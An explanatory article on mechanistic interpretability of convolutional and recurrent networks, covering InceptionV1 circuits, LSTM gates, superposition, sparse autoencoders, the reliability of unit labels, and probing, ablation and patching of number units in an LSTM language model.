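# How the parts of convolutional and recurrent networks interact: methods and findings of mechanistic interpretability

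## How convolutional and recurrent networks compute

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network by finding its working parts and showing how they combine to produce the output. A neural network computes in stages. Each stage multiplies its input numbers by stored constants, called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next stage. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are right on many examples. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers who want to know how a network distinguishes a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog have to work it out from the weights and from the numbers that flow through the network, called activations.

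Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that began in the online journal Distill in March 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a classifier's output but don't show what happens inside the network. The first article in the series, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), mentions in its author notes an effort, under way since 2018, to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

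The word is now used much more broadly. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings, the loosest of which covers all research on interpreting AI. In the narrowest, used here, an explanation is mechanistic if it identifies causes by showing how some of the network's internal quantities determine others on the way from input to output. Showing that a unit's activity correlates with something in the input is not enough. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* uses a similar test to separate mechanistic from concept-based interpretability.

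*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. Testing cannot cover all possible inputs to a network, because their number grows exponentially with the number of input values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A programmer faces the same difficulty with an unfamiliar program and gets round it by reading the code, which is finite. A network's weights correspond to the compiled code and its activations to the contents of memory. The programmer must still divide that memory into variables with separate meanings, and someone interpreting a network must do the same with its activations.

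Interpretability researchers studied convolutional and recurrent networks first. The Circuits researchers began with InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and the first close analyses of language networks, from 2016 on, mostly concerned recurrent ones. These networks are also small enough to explain in detail. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough, according to Distill, for a group to study one by one. Recurrence has also returned in current language models such as Mamba.

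### Convolutional layers

An image enters a convolutional network as a stack of grids, one each for red, green and blue. Each grid is a channel. A convolutional layer turns this stack into a new one by sliding a small array of weights, the kernel, across it. At each stop the layer multiplies the numbers under the kernel (the patch) by the kernel's weights, adds the products together with a constant, the bias, and applies a nonlinearity. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. For output channel $k$ at position $(p,q)$:

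$$y_k(p,q) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} K_{k,c,i,j}\; x_c(p+i,\,q+j)\Big)$$

Here $c$ indexes the input channels and $i,j$ index the positions inside the kernel. The weights for one output channel form a filter.

Suppose a 2×2 filter on a single input channel has −1 throughout its left column and 1 throughout its right. On a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the weighted sum is 2. A uniform patch gives 0. A patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The output channel therefore shows where the image goes from dark to bright, left to right.

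*Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (2019) gives a slightly larger example. The input has three channels of 3×3 numbers, the filters are 2×2, and there are two output channels. The kernel fits in four positions, so the two output channels hold eight numbers in total. The kernel has 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 weights, while a layer with a separate weight from every input number to every output number would need 27 × 8 = 216. Writing each patch as a column of twelve numbers turns the whole operation before the bias and ReLU into a single product of a 2×12 matrix and a 12×4 matrix.

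Reusing weights across positions makes a convolutional network much easier to interpret, because an explanation of what a filter does at one position holds at all the others. It also makes the weights easy to inspect. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two layers as a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a small two-dimensional grid that can be viewed as an image. A positive weight in the grid means that activity in the input channel at that offset raises activity in the output channel, and a negative weight means that it lowers the output channel's activity.

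Depth would be pointless without a nonlinearity such as ReLU, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single linear layer whose weight matrix is the product of theirs.

### Branches and residual sums

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, which is built mostly from modules in which four branches process the same input in parallel. One branch applies 1×1 filters, which mix channels at a single position. Two others apply 3×3 and 5×5 filters. The fourth takes the maximum over a small neighbourhood (max pooling) and then applies 1×1 filters. The module concatenates the four branches' output channels into a single stack. In the module that the Circuits articles call mixed3b, the branches supply 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, 480 in all. A channel in one branch cannot use another branch's output until the next module, where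 every branch receives all 480 channels.

Large filters require a lot of computation, so Szegedy and colleagues put a layer of 1×1 filters in front of them to reduce the number of channels. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch reduces 256 input channels to 32 before applying its 96 large filters. This takes about 85,000 weights, against 614,400 without the reduction. The extra layer makes interpretation slightly harder. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and treat the product as one connection, which ignores the ReLU between them. The question of what the branches in the later layers specialise in was still open when *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) took it up again.

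Residual networks combine their layers by addition. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, started from a puzzle about depth. A plain network of 34 layers made more errors on the ImageNet validation images than one of 18 layers (28.54 per cent against 27.94), and it did worse on its own training images too, so overfitting could not be the reason. Yet the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and passed the result through the extra layers untouched. Their remedy was to make passing things through the default:

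$$y = x + F(x)$$

where $x$ is the input to a block of two or three layers, $F(x)$ is what those layers compute, and the addition goes channel by channel. With this change the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 per cent, and He and colleagues went on to train networks of 152 layers.

Two such blocks in a row give

$$x_2 = x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2\big(x_0 + F_1(x_0)\big)$$

so the result is a sum with one term for the original input and one for each block. For this reason Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, suggest that one can see the blocks of a residual network as parallel branches, at least to some extent. The qualification matters. The second block reads the output of the first, and its term changes whenever that output does. He and colleagues also applied a ReLU after each addition, so in their networks the tidy sum holds exactly only where that ReLU changes nothing.

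### Recurrent networks and unrolling

Text, sound and game play arrive as sequences, and their length varies. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. The plain version updates it by

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ the previous hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, and $f$ is a nonlinearity such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each number in the hidden state is a unit. The network's only access to earlier inputs is through $h_{t-1}$, so whatever it needs from them later has to survive in that vector.

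Writing out three steps shows what kind of object this is:

$$h_3 = f\Big(W f\big(W f(W h_0 + U x_1) + U x_2\big) + U x_3\Big)$$

This is a three-layer network. A recurrent network unrolled over $T$ steps in the same way is $T$ layers deep, with the same weights in every layer and a new input at each. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that even a network with a single recurrent layer is deep in this sense. Designers often stack several recurrent layers, each taking the hidden states of the layer below as input. With $L$ layers, a signal from the first input passes through $T + L - 1$ updates to reach the final state of the top layer.

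Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, trained one of their networks on Yelp restaurant and business reviews that average 160 words. A recurrent network that reads a review of that length word by word applies its update 160 times, whereas the convolutional network InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights. But the recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so there is only one set to understand however long the sequence, much as a convolutional filter needs explaining only once for all positions. The state those weights act on changes from step to step.

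Repeating the same update at every step makes it hard for plain recurrent networks to learn to use information from far back. If the hidden state is one number and there is no nonlinearity, then $h_t = w h_{t-1} + u x_t$, and an input's contribution is multiplied by $w$ at every step. After 50 steps, about half a per cent of the contribution remains if $w = 0.9$, while it has grown more than a hundredfold if $w = 1.1$. The corrections that training sends back through the unrolled network scale in the same way.

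### The LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, deals with this by making the factor adjustable. It carries two vectors between steps, the hidden state $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$, which serves as the longer-lasting store. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) presents its gates as multiplicative devices that regulate the flow of information. Six equations define an update (in Murdoch and colleagues the letters differ: they write $W$ for the input weights and $V$ for the hidden-state weights):

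$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the gates. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each entry of the old cell state the network keeps. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate new content, between −1 and 1, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it goes into the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. The gates at the next step and any later layer take this hidden state as input.

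If one entry of an LSTM's cell state is 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the candidate is 0.5, the entry's new value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden state's matching entry is 0.5 × tanh(1.85), or about 0.48. With an output gate of 0, that entry would be 0, but the cell would still hold 1.85. An LSTM can therefore store information for many steps without any visible trace in its hidden state, so inspecting only $h_t$ can miss it.

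When the forget gate is fully open (equal to 1), the cell update becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. This has the form of the residual sum, with time steps in place of blocks. Unlike a residual network's shortcut, which is always open, the forget gate can close at any step, depending on the input and the hidden state.

LSTMs can be small. Murdoch and colleagues trained one with 168 hidden units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each word is input as a vector of 300 numbers, so by the equations above the LSTM has about 315,000 weights and biases. A ConvLSTM replaces the LSTM's matrix multiplications with convolutions, so its hidden state is a grid.

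### Interaction

If every part of a network simply added its contribution to the output, one could explain it by listing the contributions. Nonlinearities and gates prevent this, because they make the effect of one input depend on another. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. For a function $F$ of two inputs, measured from a baseline $(a_0, b_0)$, it is

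$$I = F(a,b) - F(a,b_0) - F(a_0,b) + F(a_0,b_0)$$

With a baseline of zero for both inputs, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 but 0 when only one is, so its output is due entirely to their interaction. For the additive unit $a + b$, the joint effect of 2 equals the sum of the separate effects, 1 and 1, so there is no interaction. The table adds a few other functions of two inputs.

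| Function | Neither | $a$ only | $b$ only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, logical AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, logical OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, exclusive OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| $a \times b$, a gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Such functions also occur outside toy examples. Olah and colleagues report connections in InceptionV1 that implement AND, OR and exclusive OR over high-level visual features.

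How much two inputs interact depends on the baseline, so a claim that they interact is incomplete without it. If both inputs of the AND unit rise from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the output rises from 1 to 3. Each input accounts for 1 of the increase, and the interaction is zero because ReLU is linear over that range. Interaction also makes it unreliable to score inputs' importance by removing them one at a time. When both inputs of the AND unit are 1, removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two scores add up to 2, twice the original output.

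Gates create interaction by multiplication. Suppose that an entry of the input gate is the sum of a part $p$ due to the current word and a part $q$ due to the earlier context, and that the candidate is likewise $r + s$. Their product is

$$(p + q)(r + s) = pr + qs + (ps + qr)$$

The term $pr$ comes from the word alone, $qs$ comes from the context alone, and the bracket is the interaction between them. The gates of a real LSTM do not split as cleanly because $\sigma$ and tanh are nonlinear, so Murdoch and colleagues had to construct a split before they could use these cross terms to score phrases.

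The film reviews give a rough indication of how much interactions matter in practice. The LSTM classified 87.2 per cent of them correctly, while a logistic regression on the bag of words, which adds up one score per word and ignores word order, reached 83.2 per cent. The two models differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that addition alone can achieve most of the accuracy on this task and that the remaining gain requires more than addition.

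The forget gate lets words interact over long distances. If the word at step $t$ drives one entry of the gate to zero, the corresponding entry of the cell loses everything earlier words put there, however far back they were. A review of 160 words contains 12,720 pairs of words that could interact in this way, not counting groups of three or more.

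## What counts as a component

Researchers must choose a network's parts before they can describe how those parts interact. At each image position, the InceptionV1 module mixed3b outputs a vector of 480 numbers. The simplest choice is to treat each number, or unit, as a component. Since a convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere in the image, researchers usually treat a whole channel as one component, and many of them also call it a unit. A component can also be a direction, which is a list of 480 coefficients. Its activity is the sum of the 480 numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient. A subspace contains every weighted sum of a few directions, which suits properties that take more than one number to describe. The largest candidate is a whole branch, such as the 96 channels of mixed3b's 5×5 branch.

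These options overlap. A unit is a direction in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0, and a branch is the subspace that its channels span. The important question is whether the pieces that the architecture singles out also carry separate meanings. There is some reason to hope that units do, although many have no single meaning. ReLU and an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, so units are more than one arbitrary set of axes among many. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, cite earlier measurements in which single units matched meaningful visual concepts more closely than random directions did.

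### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The "double curve" unit in mixed3b is a mild case. It responds to curves in two very different orientations, so its activity alone does not determine which orientation is present.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition that requires the directions to overlap and a single decoder to be able to recover every feature's value to within a stated error.

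One of the survey's examples fits three features into two units. It places three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart: $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The hidden vector is $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3$, where each $f_i$ is zero or positive. To read a feature back, the decoder takes the activity along its direction and applies ReLU:

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h)$$

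| Active features (value 1) | Hidden vector | Values read back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

Both units are polysemantic. The first is positive for feature 1 and negative for the other two, and the second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. When only one feature is active, the overlap adds −0.5 to each of the other two readings, which ReLU removes, so recovery is exact. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in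 10,000, compared with half of inputs if each is active half the time.

But a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer with two units stores two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Both units respond to both features, but because the directions are perpendicular, rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features completely.

Superposition also makes a low score from a linear probe weak evidence that a network lacks a feature. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Shi and colleagues consider two features in one unit, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Estimating the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ gives the right answer unless both are active. If each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, this decoder accounts for 99 per cent of the variance in each feature, whereas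 the best linear decoder accounts for 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold rarely active features in overlapping directions, one can try to recover them by looking for a large set of directions of which only a few are needed at a time. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns such a set, called a dictionary. It approximates an activation vector $x$ by

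$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the learned directions, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero or positive. A layer of weights followed by ReLU computes the strengths from $x$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\Big\| x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

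The penalty favours descriptions with few active features. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty simply by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser descriptions but a less accurate reconstruction.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the first five layers, which the Circuits researchers had catalogued unit by unit. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many directions as units. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the 96 channels of the 5×5 branch, for which a dictionary eight times as large has 768 directions.

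The autoencoder split several units that had been hard to describe into simpler features. The Circuits researchers had been unable to categorise unit 44 of the layer conv2d1, which the autoencoder split into detectors for brightness gradients in various orientations, for colour contrast and for more complex edge patterns. It also split a mixed3b unit that responded to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one in the same orientation.

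Curve detectors offered a stricter test because earlier work had mapped them closely. Each curve unit in mixed3b responds most strongly to curves in one orientation, and together the units cover all orientations except for some gaps. Gorton drew artificial curves in many orientations and radii and measured the responses. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to orientations in the gaps. A catalogue of single units would omit these additional curve detectors, since each exists only as a combination of units.

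The double curve unit, number 359, decomposed mainly into three features: one for each curve and a third for the double curve. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curve features grew. This fits the idea that the unit holds two features in superposition. It also shows that the list of features depends partly on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses.

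Gorton presents these results as examples and does not claim a general trend. They show what the features respond to, but not what the network does with them, which would take an intervention such as removing a feature and measuring the effect. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that distinguishes being able to read a feature's value, having found the network's own direction for it, and having shown that the network uses it. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who constrained sparse autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from a random starting point, and found that these scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Good scores are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Testing the features on artificial curves gives better evidence, because it checks a specific prediction about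 each one.

### Branches

The branches of an Inception module are an obvious choice of larger component. Voss and colleagues argued in 2021 that the branches specialise, and that mixed3b's curve detectors are concentrated in its 5×5 branch. They suggested that branches specialise during training because the two halves of a branch adapt to each other, with features that form in the first half making related features more likely to form in the second. If specialisation were complete, one could explain a module branch by branch.

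Gorton at first assumed something close to this, so the mixed3b autoencoder was trained on only one branch. A later experiment trained an autoencoder on all 480 channels and measured how much of each feature's positive weight fell on the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80 per cent of its weight there, others had almost none, and many were spread across branches. The concentrated features were disproportionately curve detectors, as Voss and colleagues would have predicted. In a preliminary look at the much later module mixed5b, a small fraction of features were highly concentrated on the 5×5 branch and most were more spread out.

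*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* studies the modules between these, mixed4a to mixed4e. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often have many features that never activate. A k-sparse autoencoder reduces this problem by dropping the penalty, keeping only the $k$ largest strengths (here 32), and setting the rest to zero. Autoencoders trained on whole modules found features on the 5×5 branches for complex geometric shapes in mixed4a, animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b, and particular kinds of animal in mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour features tended to lie on the 1×1 branches. The study gives examples rather than a full survey.

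In mixed4d, the features for animal parts had between 40 and 60 per cent of their weight on the 5×5 branch. That branch supplies only 64 of the module's 528 channels, so a feature spread evenly over all channels would have about 12 per cent of its weight there, or 35 per cent if the share is a ratio of Euclidean lengths. The features favour the branch, but roughly half of each feature's weight lies on other branches. Removing a branch would damage many features but cleanly remove few, so branches are useful for locating features but are poor components.

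### Units in recurrent networks

A single unit in a recurrent network can also respond to many different inputs. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained LSTMs to predict the next word in a standard collection of English text. They computed the average change in each cell-state unit when the network read each word. The relation was many-to-many: a word generally changed almost every unit, and a unit could respond strongly to many words. In an LSTM with 200 cell units per layer, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

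When Ming and colleagues grouped units and words together, prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by" fell into one cluster, and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" into another. This suggests that the LSTM represents grammatical categories across groups of units, although some single units have clear roles, such as the number units that track whether a subject is singular or plural. Averages also hide the effect of context. In a related network trained on restaurant reviews, "though" caused a much larger shift towards negative sentiment in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than when the two clauses were swapped.

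Groups of units are still compatible with the idea that every feature is a direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a case that is not. They studied the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM with only one state vector:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

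The gate $z_t$ sets how much of the old state the new content $u_t$ replaces. The network read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order, receiving each symbol it produced as its next input.

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that the GRU's final state has a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. To test this, they searched for such subspaces and replaced the contents of some with those from another sequence. If the guess is right, the GRU should output the original sequence with only those symbols changed. This worked only in large networks. A second guess, with one subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, also worked in medium-sized ones. Neither guess worked in small networks with 48 or 64 units, even though these did the task almost perfectly.

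| Units in the GRU | Sequences repeated correctly | Edit by position subspace | Edit by pair subspace | Edit by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The gates gave the clue. In the small networks they closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, so that each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. If the scales were 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence A, B, C would give

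$$h = a + 0.1\,b + 0.01\,c$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the symbols' vectors. The output layer picks the dominant one, A. The GRU receives A as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves B dominant. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. To change the second symbol to D, one adds $0.1\,(d - b)$. They learned the vectors and scales for such edits from data, and the last column of the table shows how often the edits worked. With the scaling parameters fixed so that the exponential decay was gone, accuracy at 64 units fell from 87 to 21 per cent.

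In this scheme a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and only its magnitude encodes its position. The sequence A, B, B would give $a + 0.11\,b$. No direction represents "B in second place", so a sparse autoencoder, which gives every feature a fixed direction, could not have a separate feature for it. Linear probes on the final state also failed to recover the symbols, but a probe designed to remove the layers one by one recovered them with 98 per cent accuracy.

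The onion scheme needs 30 directions to encode 30 symbols in nine positions, whereas a separate direction for each symbol in each position would require 270 in a 64-dimensional state. It suits sequences that the network reads out in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues found it only in small GRUs. The edits by magnitude also work in large GRUs, whose gates close in sequence too. The learned scales can imitate this closing, so the edits' success does not show that large GRUs use onions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can learn such representations but did not test this. Even so, the onions in small GRUs refute the claim that networks encode every feature as a direction.

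### The reliability of unit labels

Whatever they choose as a component, researchers have to determine what it represents. They usually label a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Starting in 2018, a series of experiments tested how reliable such labels are.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units with a clear preference matter more to the network. They scored each unit's preference for one class of image as

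$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average over all others. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured the damage. In a small fully connected network, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on small photographs the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers: the more selective a unit, the less its removal hurt. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods built on highly selective units might mislead.

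Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of damage. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and a unit's selectivity predicted this kind of damage well.

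The two results are compatible, and the reply seems right that a unit labeled as a bed detector should matter for recognizing bedrooms and not waterfalls. Morcos and colleagues also measured selectivity only for classes, so a curve detector that serves hundreds of classes would score low even though its label is clear. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that such experiments cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because they remove units only after training.

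Feature visualisation, the other common source of labels, starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until it activates a unit as strongly as possible. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether InceptionV1 processes such images as it does photographs. The test used units in the last layer, where the correct label is known. If the network processes both alike, the image made for a "cat" unit should activate the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. Similarity was measured on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The visualisations scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their similarity rose only in the last third.

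They also proved that the problem applies however the images are made. Knowing a function's maximum and minimum, and where it reaches them, does not in general allow one to predict its other values better than by guessing the midpoint. For example, the AND and OR units from the table of interactions both give their highest output when both inputs are 1 and their lowest when both are 0, but when only one input is 1, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1. This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, together with other methods to test them. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) proposed a visualisation technique based on matching distributions, meant to avoid the repetitive patterns and artefacts of earlier methods. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) offers a common framework, with sanity checks, for testing descriptions of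 units.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image models and found none with clearer units than InceptionV1, the oldest. The largest model had 13 times as many parameters, and so more room to give each feature its own unit, and some models had trained on 400 million images instead of one million. The study covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from people. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right about 80 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and did worse when the examples were feature visualisations.

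Even the 80 per cent overstates how well the labels describe the units, because the two new photographs were the most and least activating in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply, and with visualisations it fell close to chance. People had learned how a unit behaves at its peak but not at other levels of activation. Gorton's study of InceptionV1 guarded against this by sampling photographs from ten levels of activation for each feature, from the weakest to the strongest.

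## What probes, ablations and patching show about an LSTM

In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb is plural because "boys" is plural, although the nearest noun before it is singular. A language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word, must carry the subject's number across the words in between to get such verbs right reliably. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used ablations and probes to trace how one LSTM does this, down to individual units. Activation patching, the other main test in mechanistic interpretability, can answer some questions that these two methods leave open.

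### What each test can establish

A linear probe for number takes an activation vector $h$ and computes

$$p(\text{plural}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on some sentences and measure accuracy on others. High accuracy shows that a linear function can extract the information from $h$, but not that the network itself does so.

Ablating a component means fixing it at a constant, usually zero or its average, and comparing the network's performance before and after. A large drop shows that the network needs the component, but not what the component does. The evidence applies only to the inputs tested, with that replacement value and every other part intact.

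Activation patching takes two runs on different inputs. The experimenter copies a component's activation from the source run into the target run, at one layer and time step, and lets the network continue from there. If the component is a subspace, and $P$ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying in it, the patched state is

$$\hat h = h^{\text{target}} + P\,(h^{\text{source}} - h^{\text{target}})$$

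For a single unit, $P$ keeps one entry. If a patch from a plural sentence makes the network prefer a plural verb in a singular sentence, the patched component carries grammatical number in a form that affects the output. Csordás and colleagues used patches of this kind to edit subspaces in GRUs.

The tests can give different results, even on a toy network. Suppose three units, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, all equal 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and the network's score for the singular verb is $h_1 + h_2$. The network chooses the singular verb if this score is positive. When the subject is singular, the intact network's score is 2.

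| Component | Probe accuracy | Score after ablation to zero | Score after a patch from a plural sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 100% | 0 | −2 |

The probe scores perfectly on $h_3$, which the network does not use. Ablating $h_1$ alone leaves the answer correct, so accuracy would not reveal that $h_1$ does half of the computation. Only patching both $h_1$ and $h_2$ reverses the answer.

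### Two units that carry number

Lakretz and colleagues studied an English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues released in 2018. It represents each word as 650 numbers, passes them through two layers of 650 LSTM units, and outputs a probability for each of 50,000 words. It learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, with no special training on agreement.

The test sentences came from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. An answer counted as correct when the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Lakretz and colleagues then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Zeroing unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, had an unusually large effect on accuracy.

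| Example | Intact accuracy | Ablated unit | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 988 | 54.2% |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | 988 | 54.0% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 776 | 48.0% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 776 | 63.7% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 776 | 78.3% |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 776 | 79.2% |
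| natural sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9% | 776 | 75.3% |

Ablating unit 988 substantially reduced accuracy only when the subject was singular, and ablating unit 776 did so only when it was plural. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the singular unit and the plural unit. Neither ablation reduced accuracy by as much as 10 points on simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Ablating the singular unit also had no comparably large effect on the Wikipedia sentences, which mix many constructions. Average accuracy on natural text would therefore not have revealed the unit's role, much as overall accuracy did not reveal the role of the bed detector that Zhou and colleagues removed from an image classifier.

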